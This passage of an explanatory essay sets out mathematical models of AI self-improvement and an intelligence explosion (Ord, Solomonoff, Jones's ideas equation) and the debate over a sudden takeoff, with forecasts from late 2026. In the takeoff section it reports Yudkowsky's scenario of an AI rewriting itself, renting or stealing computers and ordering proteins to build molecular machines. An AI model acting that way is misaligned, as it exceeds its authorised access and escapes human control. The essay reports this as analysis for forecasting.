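The curve has a vertical asymptote if this total is finite, but not if it is infinite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The speed must also stay above zero throughout, or *A* stops growing. For *f*(*A*) = *kA*² the integral is 1/(*kA*₀), and for *f*(*A*) = *kA* it is infinite.

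Mathematicians call this test Osgood's condition. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, turn it into a safety rule under which operators would cap power or slow their systems enough to keep the integral infinite. This would rule out an asymptote but not, by itself, a double exponential, which people also couldn't keep up with for long.

### Steps that take time

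In all these equations, improvement feeds back at every instant. Real AI development goes in rounds. Researchers find a better method, train a model with it, and only then have a better model to do research with. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

If rounds have a fixed length, no vertical asymptote is possible, however large the gains, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if *f*(*A*) = *A*², *A* starts at 1 and time is counted in rounds, *A* reaches infinity at time 1 in the continuous version. In the version with rounds, *A* is only 2 at time 1, and then grows double-exponentially to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the next four rounds.

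The same holds if generation times vary but never drop below some minimum. To get an asymptote they must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Let *T*ₙ be the length of round *n* and Δ*A*ₙ the gain it brings. Ord's theorem states that *A* has an asymptote exactly when two conditions hold:

- The sum of all the *T*ₙ is finite. Ord calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time.
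- The sum of all the Δ*A*ₙ is infinite. This is the *boundlessness condition*.

If the first condition fails, any given date arrives after finitely many rounds, so *A* is still finite then, however large the gains from each round. If only the second fails, infinitely many rounds go by, but however quickly they do, *A* stays below a finite ceiling, like the machines in the last section that score 2, 2.5, 2.75 and so on but never reach 3.

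Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, each round multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*, but there is no asymptote because the rounds shorten slightly too slowly, taking 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. In the second, the gains are only 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, but round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is just fast enough to produce an asymptote.

In the case without an asymptote, *A* starts at 1, rises to 2, 8 and 2,048 over the first three rounds, and has 620 digits after the fourth, 25 months in. In the case with an asymptote, *A* takes about 64 years to gain 100 points and reaches the asymptote after about 100 years. Anyone living through both would find the first far more explosive. Whether growth has a vertical asymptote depends on infinitely many rounds, so it can be a poor guide to the first hundred.

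Generation time is different from doubling time. A round that takes one month and doubles *A* has the same doubling time as a round that takes two months and quadruples it, but half the generation time. If the generation time stays constant but each round multiplies *A* by more than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero and growth is superexponential, but there is no vertical asymptote.

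### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built a model with an asymptote in 1985, and Ord reduces it to a simple case. AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and they run on those computers. Each time computer speed doubles, the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next ones take one year, six months, three months and so on. These times add up to four years, so speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

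If, for example, nobody can build and install new chips in less than three months, the generation time cannot fall below that.

| Time since the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a floor of 0.25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

The two paths are identical until three months before the supposed infinity. After that, the second doubles every quarter, which is steep but ordinary exponential growth. Its growth rate rises from 41% a year during the first doubling to a steady 1,500% a year. Of the four things people call a discontinuity, the floor removes singular growth and, in the long run, superexponential growth, but it leaves a very large, lasting change in the growth rate.

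Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used more cautious figures. He had the cost of computing halve every four years, and every two once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. He also made the growth of the artificial community depend on money. With *c* for the size of the whole community (1 at the start), *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys and *R* for annual spending, his equations are

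d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.1733 × *c*

In the first equation, the community grows with the computing that people buy for it. In the second, the price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of the community, and the constant 0.1733 halves the price every four years when *c* is 1. *R* is 1 if a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. With *R* at 1, the model reaches infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51, so spending less delays the asymptote but cannot prevent it.

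Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, but he thought that a hundredfold larger community within the 11 years was very likely. In his equations, the community reaches that size only about six weeks before infinity. In the year before that, it grows from roughly ten times its original size to a hundred. His forecast therefore relies on the part of the curve where doublings take weeks and where delays in building and installing hardware ought to matter most.

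In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec asked how far such a model could be weakened before the asymptote disappeared. He first assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed. Human researchers working at a steady pace then produce exponential progress, while computers that do the research themselves produce an asymptote. He considered this assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. The model still has an asymptote if computing power grows only as the square of knowledge, but progress is exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge.

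His result implies that machine speed need not double with each generation to reach a vertical asymptote. If machines of generation *n* are *n* times as fast as the first, the rounds last 2 years, 1, ⅔, ½ and so on, and there is no asymptote. If they are *n*² times as fast, the rounds last 2 years, ½, 2⁄9, ⅛ and so on, and speed becomes infinite after about 3.3 years. The exact border lies just above *n* log *n* log log *n* and so on, the same series of logarithms that separates continuous equations with an asymptote from those without one.

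### What the curve measures

So far *A* has stood for "the level of a technology". Computing speed has an almost uniquely correct scale, but intelligence doesn't, and the choice of scale can change the kind of growth *A* shows.

In chess, the same progress can be linear or exponential, depending on how it is measured. Leaving draws aside, a player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's has odds of about ten to one of winning. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third each year. This is because an Elo rating is, apart from constants, the logarithm of playing strength. In the equation for feedback, *r* is 1 if *A* means strength and 0 if it means rating.

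This complicates any attempt to estimate *r* from a chart. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating it from logged benchmark scores, and claim that the estimate does not depend on how one rescales the error scores used in the capability measure. The chess example shows that this cannot be true for every rescaling.

Singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, depends less on the choice of scale. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. Two measures that always go to infinity together therefore agree on whether and when there is an asymptote, though they may disagree on whether growth is faster than exponential. Measuring a jump in years of the earlier trend is robust for a similar reason. A chess program that jumps to the level the trend would have reached in ten years is ten years ahead in both Elo and odds, provided that people extend the same trend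 in both.

One measure can go to infinity while another stays finite. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks and the failure rate drops by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Reliability | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column shows singular growth, with the same hyperbolic shape as the last column of the first table, while reliability rises in a straight line. In year 10 the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of this kind, which is not paradoxical, and it may still be useless at others. Ord compares this to black holes, where an early description had an infinity at the edge that physicists eventually traced to their choice of coordinates.

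He adds that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, behaves rather like the last column. It could go to infinity if a system became perfectly reliable at the software tasks in the test, even if that system still lacked creativity or was slow to learn from few examples. Computing efficiency has a similar weakness, because unlimited computing power might not help much with work that has no clear way to score an answer. An asymptote in either measure would be striking, but it would not establish that the system surpassed people in general.

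### An explosion that runs into limits

Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. They vary enormously between parts of AI development. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades to develop, while better methods for the main training run take months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a system good, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

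He therefore considers a course with four phases plausible:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at its old rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. The growth rate climbs, so this phase looks superexponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, much faster than before.
4. Capability nears some ceiling, growth slows, and the whole curve turns out to have been an S-shape.

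The third phase also assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. If each round adds a fixed amount instead, capability rises along a straight line once the floor is reached. Ord lists several ceilings that might come first, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks and the lack of data on things that people rarely write down. An explosion could stop well short of perfect intelligence, and two explosions might stop at different levels of capability.

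No phase in this sequence contains a jump in level. The sequence is not strictly superexponential either, because that term describes growth over infinite time and the second phase ends. Ord accepts that his categories describe infinite curves and that the real curve is finite. He hopes the categories will still be useful, as the mathematics of infinite growth often is, but has no proof that they will be.

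Ord's results also make an explosion harder to recognise while it is happening. Suppose some measure of AI, *A*, grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Someone who knew only the equation with *A*ʳ would conclude that an asymptote was coming. But if the pattern continues, *A* grows roughly as *e* to the power 0.05*t*², with *t* in months, which has no asymptote. The blow-up condition depends on the whole path of growth, and measurements cover only a short stretch of it. Finding *r* above one over that stretch is some evidence for an explosion, and Ord suggests also watching how *r* changes and how far generation times could fall. Tiny differences decide the outcome near the border between kinds of growth, and the available measurements are rough.

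Ord proposes that leading AI companies report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. The most important unknown is the minimum generation time. If each generation doubles capability, a minimum of one year means capability doubles every year, while a minimum of one month means it grows about 4,000-fold a year. Neither case has a vertical asymptote, and Ord does not estimate which is closer to the truth.

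## The argument over a sudden takeoff

If each round of self-improvement takes months, outsiders have time to notice it, copy it or try to stop it. People who expect a sudden takeoff think that one AI system could get through many rounds before anyone else caught up. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI comes to match human AI researchers.
2. Gains in ability produce further gains, and the process doesn't peter out.
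3. No slow input, such as a new chip factory, holds the loop back.
4. Small changes in design can carry a system from below the human level to far above it.
5. One project can therefore outrun all the others.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave perhaps the fullest defence of a sudden takeoff. In his typical scenario, a project at a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government starts a string of self-improvements that does not level off. The AI rewrites its own software and rents or steals more computers. Then it works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular machines. Yudkowsky thought the period before superintelligence might last years or seconds.

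The premises can fail separately. If gains stop producing further gains, progress tapers off. If no project can get ahead of the rest, change may still be extremely fast, but the whole economy speeds up together.

### When AI matches human researchers

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a system of at least human level, "AI+" for one smarter than the smartest human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the smartest human as the smartest human is beyond a mouse. He argued that people will build AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and AI++ soon after that, unless something such as a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents this. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so someone can accept his whole argument without expecting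 a sudden takeoff.

His step from AI to AI+ depends on how people reach human-level AI. If they use a method that they can keep improving, such as a learning algorithm, they can go beyond the human level. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve that method to produce greater intelligence.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), objected that such arguments treat human intelligence as a special tipping point when it is only one level among many. He is right that nothing in nature makes the human level special, but it matters here because humans do the research. Once AI does it as well and more cheaply, the pace of research no longer depends on how many people a company can hire.

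Paul Christiano argued against a sudden takeoff in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at some job, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has large effects. Before an AI that makes research ten times faster, there should be one that makes it five times faster, and before that one that makes it twice as fast. The AI that matches human researchers would then arrive in a world that its predecessors had already transformed, and it would have to compete with them.

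A defender of a sudden takeoff can reply that the slightly worse version might be close to useless. Yudkowsky expected a "bottleneck or breakthrough" pattern, in which a self-improving system either gets stuck without outside help or takes off, with only a narrow border between the two. Chain reactions partly support both his view and Christiano's. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others on average, one improvement yields ten in total, but at 0.99 it yields a hundred and at 0.999 a thousand. The effects therefore grow large before the average reaches the threshold of one, as Christiano says, but people get a long warning only if the average rises slowly.

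Yudkowsky also thought the process could start with a machine much less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine. Natural selection produced human intelligence even though it cannot plan ahead or write a paper on computer science, so a designer does not have to be smarter than people. It may instead need a great deal of brute force. By one estimate he cites, natural selection went through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before producing humans.

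### Whether gains keep producing gains

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, wrote the question as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As long as people do most of the design work, optimisation power grows only as fast as they add staff and equipment. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system does most of that work itself, so optimisation power rises with its intelligence.

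This alone does not produce faster-than-exponential growth. Suppose the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, then d*I*/d*t* is proportional to *I*, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows linearly. Growth is faster than exponential only if recalcitrance falls as *I* rises, or if effort rises faster than *I*, perhaps because a smarter system also earns money to buy more computers.

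Bostrom thought recalcitrance could be low near the human level. If a project lacked only one key insight, it might already have plenty of computing power and all the text on the internet to use when the insight came. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives reasons for and against this view. Computing has become cheaper at a steady rate, which suggests low recalcitrance, but manufacturers were also making ever more of it, so the fall in cost may reflect rapidly growing effort. People who optimise a single system also usually find that each further gain takes more work.

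Chalmers framed the same issue as a "proportionality thesis". In the 2012 wording that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that can then be designed. If every generation is 10% better than the last, ability is about 11 times higher after 25 generations. If the gain starts at 10% but halves with each generation, the total improvement is only about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers found the thesis plausible because small differences in ability seem to make large differences in what people can design. For example, Alan Turing was not many times more intelligent than an average person, but he could design far better machines.

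David Thorstad, another philosopher, replied in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such comparisons support the thesis for at most a few steps, all close to the human level, while the argument needs it to hold for a great many. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that the available evidence points the other way. Ideas get harder to find in many fields, and exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement, as in chess. I find the chess evidence weaker than the rest, since a linear gain in Elo rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning.

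Walsh adds that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. A person can play chess for decades without learning how to train chess players. This distinction matters less for AI research, where the task is to make AI systems better, but how much better they would become remains an open question.

Yudkowsky set out the pessimistic case himself and named it the "intelligence fizzle". In this case, an AI that invests an amount of work *w* in improving itself gets back only log *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the first return is 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting it raises the total return to 6.915, where it stays. Millions of copies of a great scientist would then achieve little more than one copy would. He rejected this case mainly because of how human intelligence evolved.

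### The evolution of humans as a test case

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same overall anatomy, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that modest changes in design can have enormous effects. He also sees no sign that these changes became harder to find as hominids evolved, since evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

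His best supporting argument starts from the human brain's energy use, which is roughly 20% of the body's total. If extra thinking had stopped improving fitness, each more efficient neural design would have led to a smaller brain that did the same thinking with less energy. Brains grew instead, so both better designs and more brain tissue must have kept improving fitness.

Yudkowsky uses population genetics to answer the objection that evolution kept up its pace only because selection for intelligence became much stronger. A mutation that makes its bearers fitter by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*. With a 3% advantage and a population of half a million, the chance is about 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations. If each new mutation had helped much less than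 the last, most would have died out and evolution would nearly have stopped.

The rival explanation is that humans crossed a one-time threshold when speech and writing let them build on one another's discoveries. On this view, the Moon landing owes more to large populations and stored knowledge than to any single brain. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be barely over the threshold, because they cannot copy skills from brain to brain as AI systems can copy files. But he concedes that the first small step across might have brought most of the benefit.

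Christiano interprets the same history differently. He argues that chimpanzees are a poor example of a "slightly worse" engineer, because evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction and hardly at all for building technology. Once cleverness and culture became advantageous, large gains were available that earlier selection had left unexploited. AI companies look for useful ability at every step and sell what they find, so they should leave fewer such gains unexploited.

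That is a good reply, but it assumes training is more direct than it is. Companies train language models largely to predict text, and particular skills can appear abruptly. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, described this in a podcast conversation reported in 张's *我們距離RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"). A model's success rate at a single task may leap from 0.5% to 90%, but the average over dozens of tasks rises smoothly. A sudden takeoff would require such a leap in a skill that limits all the rest of AI research.

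AI development also differs from evolution in its method. Hominid brains grew fourfold in about five million years, while the computing power that companies use to train leading models grows fourfold every year. Yudkowsky concluded from evolution that intelligence can improve without exponentially more hardware. That may be possible, but people have not improved AI that way so far.

### Rounds that do not wait for factories

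Yudkowsky illustrated the importance of delays with the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The reaction grew slowly enough to allow this because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from fission products that took time to break down. Without these late neutrons, each neutron would have led to only 0.9946 new ones, too few to sustain a reaction. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought the average to 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

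He thinks self-improvement could have a factor well above one and almost no delay. For that to happen, an AI must make large gains with computing power it already has or can quickly rent. It would have a strong incentive to look for quick gains first, because they compound. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, reinvested for a year, grows to more than 6,000 times the original sum, far more than one that returns a hundredfold in a year.

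The obvious objection is that the quick gains run out. Thorstad argues that the slowest necessary input limits the whole process, and AI research needs experiments, which take computing power and time. O'Neill gave the example of the company Cursor, which tests its Composer model every five hours and releases the new version if it has improved. But after hundreds of small updates aimed at narrow tasks, models trained with some common methods begin to forget their earlier, more general abilities. In the same conversation, Beren Millidge of the company Zyphra said that a base model eventually stops benefiting from further training, so developers have to train a new one, which takes much longer than five hours.

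Current forecasters disagree mainly about whether software improvements alone can keep the loop going. They call this possibility a "software-only singularity", though most mean very fast progress rather than literally infinite progress.

### One project or many

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the last premise on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson sees ability as the accumulation of many small innovations. In his view, any one organisation makes only a tiny share of them and gets the rest by buying, copying or hiring. He asked readers whether they would believe an imaginary company, UberTool, if it claimed that its tools improved one another so fast that it would soon outgrow the world economy. Douglas Engelbart, an inventor of the computer mouse, had tried something similar in the 1960s, when his laboratory built computing tools partly to build better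 ones. The laboratory never outran the rest of the industry, which eventually adopted his ideas.

Hanson expects rapid growth but doubts that one project could capture most of it. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted in 1998 that the world economy's doubling time would eventually fall to between a month and a year.

Yudkowsky replies that how much knowledge is shared depends on circumstances. In 2013 China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they fell further behind. A single AI project could pull ahead in the same way if it had few rivals, the projects kept their methods secret, and their systems were too different to share improvements.

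The faster growth is, the more a small head start matters. Suppose two projects follow the same path and one is seven days ahead. The leader is about 18% better if ability doubles every month, but 128 times better if it doubles every day. This is why Yudkowsky, who expected very fast growth, also expected one winner. He admitted, though, that the success of open-source chess programs had moved him towards Hanson's view.

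There is now evidence for both views. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is the secrecy Yudkowsky had in mind. But developers of open models train them on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in the conversation with O'Neill and Millidge that all these models now write like Claude. Christiano said in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that security at the leading companies is too weak to stop others from stealing either a very powerful system or the methods for building it. A single project could therefore keep its lead only if it improved faster than others could copy or steal from it.

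### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts studied how often other technologies have jumped suddenly. Its researchers collected suggestions of possible jumps and examined a few dozen trends, such as the size of ships and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They fitted a trend to the earlier data in each case and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented.

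A 2020 summary lists ten events that each clearly amounted to more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate on at least one interesting measure. It lists another 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

Large jumps do happen, but the researchers looked for them where people already suspected them, so the share of trends with a jump in their sample overstates how common jumps are. A jump in one measure may also not appear in another. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but they were so expensive at first that they did not clearly release more energy per dollar.

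I would use these figures only as a starting point. They suggest that a jump worth a century of progress is unlikely for any one technology in any one decade. However, none of these technologies did the research that improved it, so the record does not show what might happen when one does. The record also covers only jumps in level, and smooth growth could still be sudden for everybody else if it were fast enough.

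### Steep progress through many models

In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI solves protein structure prediction during its intelligence explosion. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020. People had designed it for that purpose, it could do little else, and no explosion followed. AlphaFold shows that one of the scenario's dramatic steps could come from a narrow tool. It does not refute the scenario, because designing molecular machines is harder than predicting the shapes of natural proteins.

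The record in mathematics is longer. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they solved open problems of the kind the mathematician Paul Erdős collected, and then a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

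Each of these models had a slightly worse predecessor that people were already using, as Christiano expected. But the models went from unreliable sums to one of the most famous problems in mathematics in only three years. That fits Yudkowsky's claim that the gap between a dull person and a brilliant one is small on a scale that runs from a bacterium to a mouse to a human. Progress inside the companies has also sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace.

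The record so far suggests steep progress through many successive models rather than a single leap. It cannot settle the question, because people still choose what to research, and the strongest claims about a sudden takeoff are about what happens once they no longer need to.

### Forecasts in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence sooner during 2026. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) had wondered why people who expected human-like AI soon were also enthusiastic about training models on tasks with checkable answers, since he thought that approach was doomed if a human-like learner was close. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly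 as early as 2027.

Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Critics say that AI proves theorems without asking deep new questions. Patel answers that AI companies care less about deep questions than mathematicians do. The companies want methods that work, and they can test whether a method makes training more efficient.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) takes up an objection from Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work lies in finding measures of progress that a model cannot game. Patel proposes several, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. O'Neill, whose view is closer to Wu's, points out that GPT began with a researcher's hunch that predicting text was a better route than playing games, and that no one had reached this idea by optimising a measure. If AI research needs more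 hunches of that sort, success in mathematics is a weaker guide than Patel thinks.

Patel expects automation to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so progress would be roughly six times faster.

On 27 November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Others gave forecasts in the same weeks, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

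| Forecaster | What they expect |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% for an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Erdil | 10–20% for the same event; median of 2040 for full automation |
| Christiano | About one in three for superintelligence within a year, if developers do not slow down |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
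| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

These are forecasts of different events, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Erdil and Kokotajlo, however, answered the same question, and they disagreed mainly about the software-only singularity. Erdil described it as a scenario in which ever better AI systems make many orders of magnitude of progress, perhaps ten years' worth in six months, using a fixed stock of computing power and roughly fixed data. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in it. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as slow learning from data will then disappear quickly.

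Nathan Lambert agrees that progress will accelerate but disagrees with the others about where it will lead. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but will not make the models dramatically different in nature.

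Christiano's forecast is the most surprising because he made the best-known case for continuity, although a continuous path can be very steep. If AI became superintelligent within a year and world output then doubled in a single year, the takeoff would count as fast under his test, since no four-year doubling would have come first.

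## Diminishing returns and the threshold for acceleration

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether software improvements alone could sustain an intelligence explosion. Much of their disagreement was about how two opposing effects balance. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Economists already had an equation for the second effect, and adding the first gives a fairly simple test of whether progress speeds up.

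### The ideas equation

The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, described the production of new ideas like this:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of new ideas. If λ is 0.5, the rate becomes only 1.41 times as high, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.

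The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time technology doubles, and if β is 2, it falls to a quarter.

With any β above zero, then, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Technology grows at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing too, and in that case

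growth rate of technology / growth rate of research = λ/β

The *return to research* is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If the return is 2, technology quadruples with each doubling of effort. Many papers call the return *r*, which is easy to confuse with the exponent *r* in the feedback equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues applied the equation to data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, they found that steady progress required ever more research. For the United States as a whole, they looked at total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. It grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 0.27. Their own, more careful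 estimate was 0.32, which puts β at about 3.1 if λ is 1.

That finding is less secure than its fame suggests. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalyzed the same data and found a similar return, about 0.25. But because productivity and research had risen together so closely, the 67 years of data held only about three years' worth of information for estimating λ and β separately. They could not rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that λ was zero, which would mean the measured research had no effect on productivity. Hardly anyone believes that, but the figure of 0.32 therefore depends on assuming that the measured research caused the growth in productivity.

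### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of AI labour is the computing power devoted to research, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, *A*. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting *L* = *C* × *A* into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × (*C* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(1 − β) = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

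If computing power stays fixed, this is the feedback equation with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above one when λ is larger than β, that is, when the return to research, λ/β, is above one. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, so long as the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Here are three cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

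| | β = 0.5 (return of 2) | β = 1 (return of 1) | β = 2 (return of 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| 3rd | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| 5th | 3 | 12 | 192 |
| All later doublings included | about 41 months | no limit | no limit |

In the first column, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the total time converges to 41 months, when *A* reaches infinity. After three years, software is 68 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 8 times in the middle column and 4 times in the last. A minimum generation time would remove the asymptote, as in Solomonoff's model.

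*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound because the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. However, the model also makes an explosion easier by assuming that AI labour can grow without needing more computing power for experiments.

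The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a return of 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues and combines it with a λ of 0.4, which makes β 0.32. If AI did all the research with those values and the first doubling took 12 months, each doubling would be only about 5% shorter than the last, and the asymptote would come 18 years after the start. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, the return would still be 1.25, but the asymptote would come in under eight years. Most of the studies below estimate only the ratio, because research and results tend to grow together, which makes the exponents hard to measure separately.

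### Measuring the return in software

Erdil and colleagues estimated the return in five areas of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program. They converted its gains in playing strength into savings in computing power, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. This gave them 255 data points over about a decade.

For each of the other four areas, they had only one average rate of progress, taken from earlier studies, and they counted the people publishing papers in the field as its researchers. With so little data, they used Bayesian statistics. They started from a wide range of possible returns, centred on 1 with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 38, and used the data to narrow it.

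| Area | Central estimate of the return | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.8 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Four of the five central estimates are above one, but only the range for the logic solvers is entirely above one. The ranges also don't account for possible error in using counts of researchers to measure research effort. If most people who publish on computer vision do nothing to advance the best systems, the true research effort could have grown much faster or more slowly than the count, which would change the estimated return.

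Chess also shows that a simple calculation can mislead. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year while testing grew 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4, but the fuller analysis gives 0.8. The division works only once both quantities are growing steadily. In chess they were not, because the program's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network.

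Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built on these figures in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gave the most weight to computer vision, which had a return of 1.4, because it was the closest of the five to modern AI. They also made a rough estimate of the return for algorithms in general, which they advised taking "with an especially large grain of salt". Algorithms' efficiency improved by a median of 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which gives a return of about 4.

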